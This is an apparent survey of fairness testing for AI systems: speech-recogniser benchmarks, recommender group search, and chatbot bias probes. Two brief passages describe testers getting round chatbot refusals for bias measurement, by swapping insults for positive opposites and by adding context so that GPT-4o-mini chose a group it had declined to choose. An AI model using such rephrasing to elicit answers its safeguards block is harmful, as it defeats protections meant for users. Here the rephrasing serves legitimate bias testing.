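Companies can query their own systems as often as they like, so their practice gives some idea of how much fairness testing would benefit from better access. For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people in June and July 2024 at a South American software company with 1,200 employees. The interviewees worked on four projects: a translator from sign language into Portuguese text, predictive models for the energy industry, language models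 for education, and facial recognition.

Most of the testing was improvised. Teams tried the system on varied people, adjusted the model based on the results and tried again. Some changed a person's shirt, position or hands in images, and others generated synthetic examples of people missing from the data. Data scientists and programmers did most of this work, while the professional testers mainly helped define scenarios.

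The teams also relied on general measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. These can reveal unfairness if a tester calculates them separately for each group, but a single figure for all users can hide it. If 95 percent of users belong to one group and the system works for all of them and nobody else, its accuracy is 95 percent. One interviewee similarly said that accuracy can mask poor performance when the data are unbalanced.

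Asked what got in the way, the interviewees described five kinds of obstacle:

- They had too little data on some groups, which made it hard to test how well the system worked for them.
- Pressure to deliver quickly cut the testing short.
- They lacked suitable tools and clear measures.
- Teams were not diverse enough or had little experience of testing AI.
- The models were opaque and sometimes invented answers.

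Several people also admitted that they hadn't checked how their systems would cope with large changes in the data, such as different lighting.

The interviews covered a single company, which can't represent the industry, and lasted only 15 to 25 minutes each. OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni picked out the first round of relevant quotations, and the researchers checked a random fifth of them against the transcripts. The interviews also took place before most of the recent fairness tests for language models appeared. Still, the teams interviewed were short of data, time and tools despite having full access to their own systems, so cheaper queries alone would probably not have changed much.

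## The view that software tests can be carried over

Software-testing researchers propose addressing shortages like those at the South American company with a program that makes its own test inputs, runs them through the system and reports suspicious results. Testers already use such programs on tabular classifiers. For speech recognisers, recommenders and chatbots, they need new ways to make inputs and compare outputs, but the rest of the procedure can stay much the same.

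Generated tests need few labels. Measuring a word error rate normally requires a correct transcript of every recording. But if a tester adds a little background noise to a recording and the transcript changes, the tester can tell that at least one of the two transcripts is wrong without knowing what the speaker said.

Such tests can also reach failures that a fixed dataset misses. Collections of stereotypes often come from social media posts, so they contain only the insults that people posted about particular groups. *BiasAsker* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) separates the insults from the groups and recombines them. If a post mocks one group's names, the program can ask a chatbot about every other group's names. According to *ASTER* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), recordings of people who stutter are not varied enough to expose most failures, and they come without a fluent version of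 the text to check a transcript against.

The method works on closed systems, because the tester only has to send inputs and read outputs. Wan and colleagues entered the questions by hand to test four assistants that had no programming interface. A developer can also rerun the generator on every release, as with Aequitas.

The test oracle is harder to carry over. Chen and colleagues point out that the oracle in traditional software testing typically relies on the output of a single input, while a fairness test has to consider outputs for different groups together. For transcripts, ranked lists and chatbot answers, the tester also has to decide how much difference between outputs is acceptable, and many of the weaknesses in the tools below come from that decision.

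### Distorted and stuttered speech

*AequeVox* (2021) describes a tool that takes real recordings of different groups of speakers and applies eight distortions that simulate different listening environments. It runs a recogniser on the clean and distorted versions and compares how much the errors rise for each group. Nobody has to transcribe the recordings, because the recogniser's output for the clean version can serve as the reference.

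Suppose noise changes 5 in 100 transcribed words for native English speakers and 15 in 100 for second-language speakers. The recogniser is then less robust for the second group, even if both groups get equally good transcripts in a quiet room. This difference matters for people who talk to their phones in kitchens, cars and train stations, and testing only on clean recordings would not reveal it.

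However, the comparison misses errors that are the same with and without noise. If the recogniser writes "fourteen" for a speaker's "forty" in both cases, the two transcripts agree and the test finds nothing. The test measures how much worse recognition gets with noise, so a tester still needs some correct transcripts to find out how accurate it is without noise.

The team tested three commercial recognisers and found gaps between groups. They also checked that people could still understand the distorted speech, since a recogniser can't fairly be blamed for missing words that no listener could make out. However, they used only 4 to 32 clips from each dataset. One or two speakers who are hard to understand could produce a wide gap in a sample that small, so the results are better evidence that the method runs than that a particular recogniser is unfair.

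ASTER takes fluent recordings and makes the speaker seem to stutter. The original and the altered recording form a counterfactual pair, and a recogniser should return the same text for both. After working out when each word and syllable starts and ends, the tool picks one of five changes at random:

- **Block:** it inserts 50 to 200 milliseconds of silence between two syllables of a word.
- **Prolongation:** it stretches a syllable to between two and four times its length.
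- **Sound repetition:** it copies a syllable two to four times.
- **Word repetition:** it copies a whole word.
- **Interjection:** it inserts a filler such as "uh", cut from elsewhere in the same recording so that the voice matches.

By default, ASTER makes 50 altered versions of each recording, and it can build a new version by adding another change to an earlier one. It gives priority to versions whose text stays close in meaning to the original and on which the recognisers disagree. Disagreement matters because the words are probably still there if some recognisers succeed, whereas the audio may be ruined if they all fail. A version stays in the pool unless another does better on both criteria.

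The versions selected this way had an average word error rate of 31 percent, compared with 48 percent for versions picked at random. Liu and colleagues take the lower rate as a sign that the selected versions are more realistic. But the search favours versions whose text stays close to the original, which would have lower error rates whether or not they sounded like real stuttering.

ASTER converts the transcript and the original text into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures how similar they are. A perfect match scores 1, and ASTER reports a suspected failure if the score is below 0.8. People then listen to the recording, because some altered clips are too garbled for anyone to transcribe.

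About 31 percent of the reported failures were false alarms, so people who use ASTER still have to check its reports, although they don't have to transcribe recordings in advance. The threshold may also miss serious errors. Transcribing "forty" as "fourteen" changes only one word, and the similarity could easily stay above 0.8.

For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues used 1,212 clips for which five speech models had all produced the same text, so most errors on the altered versions should come from the added stuttering. On the stuttered speech, four open-source recognisers had word error rates of 23 to 27 percent, and three commercial ones had rates of 12 to 16 percent. The results are not a good guide to choosing among the commercial products, because Microsoft's Azure had the lowest error rates in the published figures but Google had the fewest errors in the paper's later analysis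 of error types.

About 35 percent of the 1,069 errors the team sorted by type were repetitions that the recogniser had written down, such as "HeHeHe plays for Pisa". Whether these are faults depends on the purpose of the transcript. ASTER's rule suits somebody dictating an email, who wants the fluent sentence, but a speech therapist might want every repetition transcribed.

Inserting a block, a short silence in the middle of a word, caused the most errors. Used alone, it produced a word error rate of 24 percent, compared with 16 percent for repeated sounds. A developer can act on this result, for example by adding recordings with pauses inside words to the training data. Spliced audio may not accurately represent the speech of a person who stutters, although volunteers in a listening test largely failed to agree on which clips were real.

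### Searching for the worst-served users

A flip test makes little sense for a recommender that tailors its lists to each user. Two people with different histories should get different lists, and there is no obvious rule for how much of the difference is fair. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore test group fairness with a tool, FairRec, that looks for the groups of users who get the best and the worst recommendations.

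The difficulty is the number of groups to check. A recommender may serve women and men about equally well on average, and do the same for young and old users, but serve older women in one profession badly. Combining sex, age and occupation in MovieLens, a set of film ratings, gives 294 groups. Combining sex, age and nationality in a music dataset gives 53,058 groups.

The tester first chooses a measure of how well each user is served. FairRec offers five. Three concern accuracy, such as the reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the item that the user wanted is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, and 0 if it is missing. Another measures how varied the list is. The fifth compares the popularity of the recommended items with the popularity of what the user chose before, to catch a system that pushes hits on people who prefer obscure films. FairRec averages the chosen measure over each group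 and defines unfairness as the widest gap:

unfairness = average for the best-served group − average for the worst-served group

To find these two groups without checking them all, FairRec uses particle swarm optimisation, a search method modelled on a flock of birds. Each particle is a group, written as a point with one coordinate for each attribute. Male doctors aged 30, for instance, are the point (0, 30, 9), where 0 stands for male and 9 for doctor. The search uses two swarms, one looking for the best-served group and the other for the worst:

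1. FairRec scatters the particles over the possible groups, placing more of them where there are more users. Many combinations contain nobody, so particles placed evenly would waste much of their time on empty groups.
2. It calculates the average for each particle's group and stores the result, so that no group needs calculating twice.
3. It moves every particle a step towards the best group that particle has found so far and the best group found by any particle, with some random movement added to stop the search from settling too early.
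4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, typically for 5 to 20 rounds, and reports the gap between the best and worst groups on record.

The third step follows this formula:

step = random movement + c₁r₁(own best − position) + c₂r₂(overall best − position)

Here r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the constants c₁ and c₂, which Guo and colleagues both set to 2, control the strength of the two pulls. Moving step by step makes sense for age, since 30-year-olds and 31-year-olds may have similar tastes. It makes less sense for occupation, because the number after the one for "doctor" could stand for any job.

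The team trained four recommendation models on four public datasets and compared FairRec with a full search of every group. On average, FairRec found about 95 percent of the true gap and took between an eighth and half as long. The saving was largest on the music data, where the full search took about four and a half hours for one model and FairRec took 35 minutes. The full search found a gap of 0.0655 in one accuracy measure, and FairRec found a gap of 0.0645. On the film data, the full search took little more than two minutes, so there was little time to save.

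Combinations of attributes mattered. Guo and colleagues also ran a tool that saves time by ignoring groups below a set size. For one model on the film data, this tool found an accuracy gap of 0.07, while FairRec found 0.24 and the full search found 0.25. Most of the gap therefore involved groups that the tool had skipped.

Small groups also make the result less reliable. One of the four datasets has 5,889 shoppers and 8,820 possible groups, so few groups can contain many people. In the test, each user's score depended on where the model ranked a single item the user had chosen. Even if a recommender treated everyone alike, the highest and lowest averages among several hundred small groups would differ quite a lot by chance. FairRec drops the smallest groups, but a developer should still confirm the gap on new data before concluding that the model works poorly for a group such as female farmers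 in their fifties.

Which model seems fairest also depends on the measure used. On the film data, DeepFM had the narrowest gap of the four models by one measure of accuracy and the widest by reciprocal rank. A company could call it either the fairest or the least fair of the four, depending on which figure it published.

FairRec's report lists the disadvantaged groups, which gives developers somewhere to start. Guo and colleagues took the worst-served 10 percent of groups and reordered their recommendation lists. For one model on the film data, this raised those groups' average reciprocal rank by 88 percent.

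FairRec works without access to the model's internals, but it needs users' attributes and histories, so an outsider could rarely run it. Even the researchers had no personal attributes for the shoppers in their Amazon dataset, so they grouped them by spending habits instead. The tool also tests only fairness to users, not to the people whose films, songs or goods are recommended.

### Asking chatbots about every group

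BiasAsker covers an unusually wide range of groups. Wan and colleagues merged three existing datasets into a list of 841 social groups, including bartenders and Buddhists, and took 8,110 properties from stereotypes that researchers had recorded in social media posts. Pairing each group with each property gives about 6.8 million combinations, and comparing two groups gives far more.

The program turns these combinations into two kinds of question. Some compare two groups, such as "Do you agree that Group A is smarter than Group B?" If the chatbot agrees, picks one of the groups or explains why one is smarter, BiasAsker records absolute bias, Wan and colleagues' term for stated bias. Other questions mention only one group, such as "Is Group A smart?" A single "yes" to such a question is weak evidence of bias, so BiasAsker looks for unequal answers across groups, or relative bias. It calculates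 the rate of favourable responses for each group and then takes the variance of those rates. If a chatbot agrees with three out of four questions about one group and one out of four about another, the rates are 0.75 and 0.25 and the variance is 0.0625.

Commercial chatbots often have filters that block offensive questions. Microsoft's Xiaobing, for example, avoided choosing when asked which of two groups was more stupid but answered when asked which was smarter. Wan and colleagues therefore wrote a positive opposite for each insult and used that instead.

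BiasAsker evaluates answers without a human. For a yes-or-no question, it checks that the answer contains any of 64 expressions of agreement, such as "of course", and no negative ones. For a choice question, it checks whether the answer names one group but not the other. For a "why" question, it looks for phrases such as "because" or "due to". It matches by similarity of wording, so close variants also count.

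Wan and colleagues tested ten systems. Those with a programming interface each received 30,156 questions, which covered 35 groups and 84 properties, a small part of the full list. The other four received 1,800 questions each. The results for five of the ten show how far the two kinds of bias can diverge:

| System | Stated bias (% of questions) | Unequal answers (variance × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Jovi (Vivo's phone assistant) | 32.8 | 3.84 |
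| GPT-3 | 25.0 | 0.32 |
| DialoGPT | 22.7 | 6.97 |
| Tencent-Chat | 6.1 | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | 2.7 | 0.85 |

ChatGPT stated a bias about a tenth as often as its predecessor, GPT-3, but its answers about different groups were less equal. For example, it agreed once in three questions that short people were smart, but never that tall people were. Its most favoured groups included old people and transgender people, whom other chatbots tended to disfavour. Wan and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's training may have taught it to avoid familiar prejudices. The comparison with GPT-3 is loose, because ChatGPT was among the systems given the smaller set of questions. Still, a tester who counted only stated bias would have missed the unequal answers.

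The paper's abstract reports that 32.83 percent of the questions triggered biased behaviour, but this is the rate for Jovi, the worst of the ten systems, and the average was about 20 percent. Jovi's figure is also doubtful, because its rate was 32.47 percent for questions about age and lower for every other attribute, and an average of these rates can't reach 32.83 percent. The overall rates for two other phone assistants, Breeno and XiaoAi, have the same problem.

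To check BiasAsker's automatic judge, two members of the team hand-labelled 2,600 answers, half of them biased. Its labels matched theirs on 93 percent of the answers. That is accurate enough to distinguish GPT-3's rate of biased answers from ChatGPT's, but if two systems both state a bias in about 3 percent of their answers, the judge's mistakes could easily determine which one looks better.

### Comparing the tone of answers

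Later tests for language models also use requests for help, in which the model may treat people differently even though it isn't asked for an opinion of them. In *GenFair*, a typical prompt describes a middle-aged Hispanic woman who wants career advice. She is a senior engineer with money troubles and no children. Giving one person several traits lets testers look for intersectional bias, which affects people with a particular combination of traits.

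GenFair builds its prompts from 15 hand-written templates with gaps for traits such as religion, occupation and marital status. After filling the gaps in many ways, it strengthens, negates or replaces some traits, then changes others to an extreme, for instance from senior to beginner. This produced 37,000 prompts, and the experiments used 7,000 of them.

GenFair creates the second input in each pair by applying one of eight metamorphic relations, such as removing a trait, swapping it for another or changing the order of the traits. A classifier then labels the tone of both answers, using categories such as happy, sad and angry. GenFair records a fault if the tone changes when the relation requires it to stay the same.

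The experiments compared GenFair with plain templates and with a version of ASTRAEA, an older tool that builds sentences from grammar rules. The figures are the share of pairs in which each method found a fault:

| Method | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GenFair | 73% | 69% |
| Templates | 54% | 51% |
| ASTRAEA | 39% | 36% |

Some of the relations change more than a trait, so these results can't mean that GPT-4 treated people unfairly in 73 percent of cases. One relation changes a nurse "recognized" for exceptional patient care into one "not recognized" for it, and an answer about the second nurse should sound less cheerful. In the paper's worked example, a young female beginner becomes a young male senior engineer, and good career advice for a beginner differs from advice for a senior engineer, whatever their sex.

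Chance could account for other faults. GenFair collects only one answer per prompt, and the paper gives the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, as 0.7 in one place and 0 in another. A temperature of 0 largely removes the randomness. Sending the same prompt twice and counting how often the tone changes would be a simple check. If it changed in 30 percent of identical pairs, a good part of the 73 percent would be noise. The paper reports no such check and no human review of the flagged pairs.

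The comparison between methods has the same weakness, because a higher fault rate shows that GenFair is a better test only if its extra faults are real. Prompts with more varied wording may simply produce more varied answers. CAFFE, the framework in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, would at least make a tester's choices easier to inspect. The survey by Zheng and colleagues also cites Meta-Fair, another tool for language models, and a study of intersectional bias in LLaMA and GPT.

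### When blunt questions miss subtle bias

BiasAsker's questions are so direct that a developer can train a model to decline them. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) object that a model might refuse to say whether one group is superior to another and still give a biased answer to a subtler version of the question. A biased model could therefore score low on BiasAsker because it declines direct questions.

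Their remedy is to generate more tests. They applied six metamorphic relations to 385 of 8,978 BiasAsker-style questions. Four relations put the question in a new context, and two rephrase it, for example by reversing the order of the groups. They used a separate language model, Claude 3 Opus, to check that each new version kept the original meaning, and discarded those that did not. A fair model should answer all versions of a question consistently.

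Six models gave between 5 and 26 percent more biased responses to the new versions than to the originals. In one case, GPT-4o-mini declined to choose between men and women when asked who was lazier, but chose men after the team added a sentence of context. The models named in the paper's examples are all small, such as GPT-4.1-mini and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, so the figures may not apply to the larger models that most people use in late 2026. The results do show that a model can pass a blunt test and fail a close variant of it.

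Some new versions of a question may be easier to defend than others. Reversing the order of two groups can't change the right answer, so a model that changes its choice is inconsistent. Adding context is more debatable because it can change what a reader thinks the question is about, even if another language model rates the meaning as the same.

Salimian and colleagues also used the reworded questions for training. Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, raised the share of safe responses from 54.7 percent to more than 88.9 percent. They mixed in ordinary questions and answers to keep the models from getting worse at other tasks. Showing a model a few good examples in the prompt worked less reliably and sometimes made it less likely to reject a biased question.

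However, the same six relations produced both the training and test questions. A model could learn to handle these changes of wording without becoming fairer in general. A stronger check would use kinds of rewording that were not used in training.

An adaptive test could supply new questions by choosing each one based on the model's earlier answers. Aequitas and ASTER similarly build on inputs that have already given interesting results, Aequitas with table records and ASTER with recordings. Salimian and colleagues fix their six relations in advance. A language test that identified which topics and contexts produced biased answers, then generated more questions like them, would be harder to prepare for. As with Aequitas, a developer would still need a separate sample of questions to estimate how often users encounter biased answers.

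## The view that speech systems should be tested on real speakers

Speech researchers usually test recognisers on recordings of real people rather than altering fluent speech, as ASTER does. Collecting recordings is slower and more expensive than generating tests, but real speech contains pauses, vowels and grammar that a tester might not think to simulate. Many of the harms that speech systems cause arise when they mishandle these features.

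### How speech systems fail people

A voice assistant has to detect when somebody has finished speaking. Lin and colleagues explain that the software does this using assumptions about how long people pause, so it can cut off a person who pauses mid-sentence for cognitive reasons. Software that works out who is speaking can also leave out children, or treat people who talk over each other as one speaker. These people get worse service even if the recogniser would have transcribed their speech correctly.

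Voice assistants often fail badly for people who stutter, which makes it hard for them to use devices designed mainly for voice control. Voices also change with age and illness, so a bank that identifies customers by voice may lock some out of their accounts.

A single misrecognised word can be dangerous in medicine. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of studies on clinical documentation, describes evidence that recognisers almost never got drug names such as metoprolol succinate right. Google's and Amazon's systems misrecognised "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which patients use to answer yes or no, more than 90 percent of the time. Lin and colleagues add that errors in dictated notes include wrong drug names and doses.

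The evidence on job interviews is less direct. Software that scores the transcript could give second-language speakers lower scores because of speech recognition errors, but the work Lin and colleagues cite found only that the transcripts were worse, not that interview scores were lower. Their evidence is stronger for automated speaking tests, where a person's first language affects their score and could keep them from getting a university place or a scholarship.

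Some people avoid these errors by changing how they speak. Lin and colleagues argue that systems built around a standard accent in effect require this of speakers with other accents. In *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), African American users said recognition errors made them feel "othered". A company's error rates don't capture this burden, because a person who puts on a different accent for the phone may get a perfect transcript.

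### Five commercial recognisers in 2020

In the best-known test on real speakers, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) ran recorded interviews through five commercial recognisers. The average word error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the recognisers got at least half the words wrong in over 20 percent of the Black speakers' samples, compared with fewer than 2 percent of the white speakers'.

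The two groups might have said different things, so the team also compared recordings in which Black and white speakers used identical phrases, and the gap persisted. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) recount in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* that this pointed to the acoustic model, the part of a recogniser that interprets sounds, rather than the language model, which estimates how likely one word is to follow another.

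Later work on vowels supports this explanation. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* links recognition errors to specific differences in vowel pronunciation, with the strongest effects for African American speakers in every system tested. Grammar also matters. Martin and Tang (2020) studied habitual "be" in more than 100 hours of African American English, as in "she be working", which means she usually works. Two recognisers made more errors on this "be" and the words around it than on other uses of "be", even after the researchers controlled for noise and speaking rate. Adding noise or pauses to standard English would never produce this use of "be".

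Matching the phrases doesn't rule out differences in recording quality, because the Black and white speakers came from separate collections of interviews. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, point out that interviewers had recorded some of the Black speakers on magnetic tape. OpenAI's recogniser Whisper had a word error rate of 56 percent on tapes from Princeville, North Carolina, but only 25 to 27 percent on digital recordings from two places in Georgia. Its error rate was 29 percent on a professionally recorded documentary with similar interviews of Princeville residents.

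This suggests that poor audio caused a large part of the errors on the Princeville tapes. But the film supplied only 316 utterances, and the speakers may not have been comparable. The wording of the Princeville interviews was also unusually hard for language models trained on the other towns to predict, so dialect probably contributed. The size of the 2020 gap is therefore uncertain, but similar gaps appear in newer recordings made on mobile phones.

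### Two sets of recordings

Many of those newer recordings come from Fair-Speech, which Meta released for testing recognisers. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how 593 people in the United States were paid to record about 26,500 voice commands, such as requests for a song. The speakers gave their own age, gender, ethnicity, income band and first language. There are 180 Black and 124 white speakers, but only 22 Native Hawaiians or other Pacific Islanders and 17 people of Middle Eastern or North African origin. The set includes no children and nobody over 65.

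Common Voice is a much larger collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. The volunteers can state their accent, age and gender, but many don't. In the part of Common Voice used for the benchmark below, the six accent groups large enough to analyse contain 2,333 of about 16,400 recordings.

Neither set can reveal every harm. Fair-Speech recordings average about seven seconds, and each contains one person giving a command. A test on these clips can't show whether an assistant would have cut the speaker off, because somebody has already decided where each command begins and ends.

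### Nine recognisers on 43,000 recordings

Many newer recognisers use a language model, trained on large amounts of text, to write the transcript. Since most of that text is standard English, the model might rewrite other dialects as standard English and widen the racial gap. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (April 2026) tested this on about 43,000 recordings from Fair-Speech and Common Voice in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*

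They chose nine recognisers. Wav2Vec2, from 2020, has no language model and converts sound directly into letters. Three versions of Whisper learned the patterns of language from transcribed audio. The other five, from the Qwen3, Canary and Granite families, contain a ready-made language model. The team compared error rates by ethnicity, accent, gender, age and first language, and summed up each comparison with a single number:

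max/min ratio = highest group's word error rate / lowest group's word error rate

A ratio of 1 means that the recogniser is equally accurate for every group. The team left out groups with fewer than 50 recordings.

Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine recognisers, but adding a language model did not widen the gap. The ethnicity ratios ranged from 2.28 to 3.68 for the five newer recognisers and from 3.13 to 4.04 for Whisper. These recognisers also differ in their training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the language model.

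The Fair-Speech results need some caution because the two papers reporting them disagree. In their benchmark paper, Ginjala and colleagues write that all the speakers read the same sentences, so differences in vocabulary can't explain the gaps. But Veliche and colleagues, who made the dataset, say that people answered broad prompts in their own words. The papers also report different error rates for Whisper-small on white speakers, 4.51 percent in the dataset paper and 10.48 percent in the benchmark. Their figures for Black speakers are much closer, at 16.99 and 18.57 percent. The error rate for Black speakers is therefore 3.8 times the rate for white speakers in the dataset paper, but 1.8 times in the benchmark. Differences in how each team cleaned up the transcripts might explain this, but neither paper shows whether they do.

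### When the worst recogniser looks the fairest

The benchmark's most useful result for testers is a paradox. These are the Fair-Speech error rates for four of the recognisers:

| Recogniser | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference in points | Max/min ratio, all ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 | 41.59% | 26.25% | 15.34 | 1.58 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.25% | 9.42% | 0.83 | 3.13 |
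| Granite-8B | 12.09% | 7.57% | 4.52 | 2.28 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.45% | 2.79% | 5.66 | 3.03 |

Wav2Vec2 is the fairest of the nine systems when measured by the ratio of the error rate for Black speakers to the error rate for white speakers. But a Black speaker who dictates a 100-word message can expect about 42 errors from Wav2Vec2 and about eight from Qwen3-1.7B, which has the lowest error rate for Black speakers. Qwen3-1.7B looks less fair because it makes fewer than three errors per 100 words for white speakers, and dividing by such a small number gives a large ratio.

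Comparing success rates instead of error rates reverses the order of the two models. If one minus the error rate roughly measures the share of words transcribed correctly, Wav2Vec2 gets 58 percent right for Black speakers and 74 percent for white speakers, a ratio of 0.79. Qwen3-1.7B gets 92 and 97 percent right, a ratio of 0.94. Under a rule like the four-fifths rule for hiring, Qwen3-1.7B would pass and Wav2Vec2 would narrowly fail.

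The ratio also depends on which groups a tester includes. Whisper-large-v3 is almost equally accurate for Black and white speakers, yet its ratio is above 3 because its error rate for Asian speakers is only 3.27 percent. Ginjala and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing each group's error rate alongside any measure of the gap.

### Invented words and inserted silence

Whisper produces its transcript one piece at a time, basing each piece partly on what it has already produced. If the sound is unclear or unfamiliar, it can add words nobody said or repeat a phrase over and over. On 511 recordings of Indian-accented English from Common Voice, Whisper-large-v3 added 495 words, or 9.62 for every 100 spoken. The smaller Whisper-medium added 1.53 per 100, and none of the recognisers with a ready-made language model added more than 3.07.

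Of the 495 added words, 213 were in repeated phrases and 236 were small grammatical words. The other 46 changed the content, as when "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". A fluent invented sentence is harder for a reader to notice than a phrase repeated ten times.

These errors gave the largest Whisper model a higher error rate than the smallest for Indian accents (19.0 versus 17.6 percent), although the largest was better overall. The 19.0 percent estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 9.46 to 43.53 percent. A few recordings with long repetitions probably account for much of that error rate.

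The team then distorted the recordings with noise, echo, blanked-out sections or added silence, much as AequeVox does. Adding silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length raised Whisper-small's accent ratio from 3.23 to 15.0. Its error rate for African accents rose 4.2-fold, while its rate for Canadian accents barely changed. The effect almost disappeared with longer silences. The African-accent group has only 51 recordings, so a few bad transcripts could produce a jump like this.

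Whisper-large-v3 behaved differently. With silence equal to three-quarters of the recording's length, its error rate fell from 19.2 to 14.5 percent for Indian accents but rose from 7.7 to 30.4 percent for accents from England. A developer could reasonably conclude that silence is risky for Whisper, but could not tell from these results which accent it will affect most.

Blanking out 30 percent of the audio narrowed the ethnicity ratio for all nine recognisers, but only because they made so many errors for everyone that the groups looked more alike, as with Wav2Vec2.

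### Separating the group from the speaker

Comparing two group averages can mislead because each person contributes many recordings. If a recogniser has trouble with one man's voice, it will make a lot of errors across his 50 recordings, but those errors are evidence about only one speaker.

In *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021) proposed mixed-effects regression to deal with this. The method predicts the number of errors in each recording:

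log(expected errors) = log(words spoken) + group effect + speaker effect + sentence effects

Because of the logarithms, the effects multiply. Suppose a recogniser makes 5 errors per 100 words for the first group and 1.5 times as many for the second. A 20-word command from the second group should then contain 20 × 0.05 × 1.5 = 1.5 errors. If the recogniser makes twice as many errors for a particular speaker in that group as is typical, the expected number is 3.

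The tester wants to estimate the group effect. The regression treats the speakers as a random sample from a larger population and estimates how much they vary. The margin of error for the group effect is wider when speakers vary a lot and there are few of them. The tester can also add terms for features of the sentence or for other speaker traits, such as age.

Liu, Veliche and Peng checked the method on simulated data with no real difference between the groups. Each group had 100 speakers and 5,000 recordings, and the speakers varied considerably. The usual comparison of averages found a significant gap in 42.6 percent of trials, and the regression found one in 5.2 percent. A sound test should find one in only about 5 percent.

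They found a similar problem in LibriSpeech, a widely used set of audiobook recordings. The usual comparison showed that a recogniser was significantly better for men on one part of the test data and significantly worse on another. Neither difference was significant in the regression. These parts have only 40 and 33 speakers, so the result doesn't show that the recogniser works equally well for men and women. On the second part, men's error rate could be anywhere from 7 percent lower than women's to 76 percent higher.

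Regression can also make a gap look wider. Veliche and colleagues applied it to Fair-Speech, using a recogniser trained on social-media videos. The average error rate was 4.90 percent for Black speakers and 4.03 percent for white speakers, but the regression estimate for Black speakers was about twice that for white speakers. One possible reason is that a few white speakers with very high error rates raised their group's average.

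Outsiders can't easily repeat this analysis, because the public version of Fair-Speech doesn't identify the speakers. In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) had to guess which recordings belonged to the same person by grouping similar voices. Ginjala and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals from individual recordings, so the margins of error in the nine-recogniser benchmark should probably be wider than published.

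### How many speakers are enough?

The number of speakers limits what any of these methods can detect. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, recommend averaging each person's error rate first and then averaging over people. They estimate the number of speakers needed in each group as

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

where δ is the gap to detect and σ is the standard deviation of error rates between speakers. The two z values depend on how often the tester will accept a false alarm or a missed gap. For a gap of 10 percentage points and a standard deviation of 15, the answer is about 35 speakers per group. Halving the gap to 5 points raises it to about 140. Recording more sentences from the same people helps only a little.

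Fair-Speech has roughly enough Black and white speakers to detect a 5-point gap between them, but the groups shrink quickly when a tester also splits them by other traits. Accounting for those traits can change the conclusions. For example, recognisers make about twice as many errors for men as for women on Fair-Speech. But the recordings of Black speakers come disproportionately from men, so the difference may have more to do with ethnicity than with gender.

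Herron, Richard and colleagues tested three speech recognisers and compared groups that differed in only one recorded trait. In these comparisons, the overall gaps by gender and age disappeared, while the gap between Black and white speakers remained. A surprising advantage for second-language speakers was also misleading, because only Black native speakers had clearly higher error rates than the other groups.

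They removed speakers with extreme error rates, reasoning that these rates probably reflected individual quirks. This step is harder to justify because, although it makes the average more stable, it may also remove the people the recogniser serves worst.

### Regression for audio language models

Audio language models can answer spoken questions as well as transcribe speech. If one group asks harder questions, the model will seem to serve that group worse. *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (Liu, 2026) extends the regression to account for question difficulty.

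The method extracts the model's internal representation of each question's text, which is a long list of numbers. It condenses the list to eight numbers and adds them to the regression as sentence effects. Questions with similar representations should be about equally difficult for the model, so the regression in effect compares how well the model answers similar questions from different groups.

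Liu tried this on 2,000 questions, half of them easy and half hard, read aloud by synthetic voices. Female voices read 800 of the hard questions and male voices read 800 of the easy ones. Liu then assigned simulated scores that depended only on difficulty. The male voices' average score was 12.4 percent higher, which looked like bias against women. After the adjustment, the difference was 0.3 percent or less.

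Accounting for differences between speakers and sentences also made apparent gender gaps in the transcription of real LibriSpeech recordings statistically insignificant. Liu tested only one model, Qwen2-Audio, and only gender. The method measures accuracy, so it would not detect whether a model gave certain voices stereotyped but equally accurate answers.

Adjusting for the sentence can also hide real unfairness. If a model has trouble with habitual "be", the regression may treat sentences containing it as difficult and subtract the resulting errors from the gap. This is reasonable when an engineer wants to know whether the model mishandles the sound of African American speech, but less so when the question is whether the product works for African American customers, who will use their own grammar. A tester should therefore report the gap with and without the adjustment.

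### When a smaller model looks better

Companies often prune models, removing parts of them to make them cheaper to run, and then check that the overall error rate hasn't risen much. Kolluri and colleagues pruned a recogniser that combines Whisper's audio encoder, the part that processes sound, with a language model. They removed the encoder's top layers two at a time, retrained the connection between the two parts and tested each version on Fair-Speech:

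| Layers removed | Error rate, everyone | Black speakers | Asian speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 13.5 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 13.1% | 15.0 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 25.2% | 34.3% | 16.3% | 18.0 | 2.10 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 26.5% | 24.5 | 1.92 |

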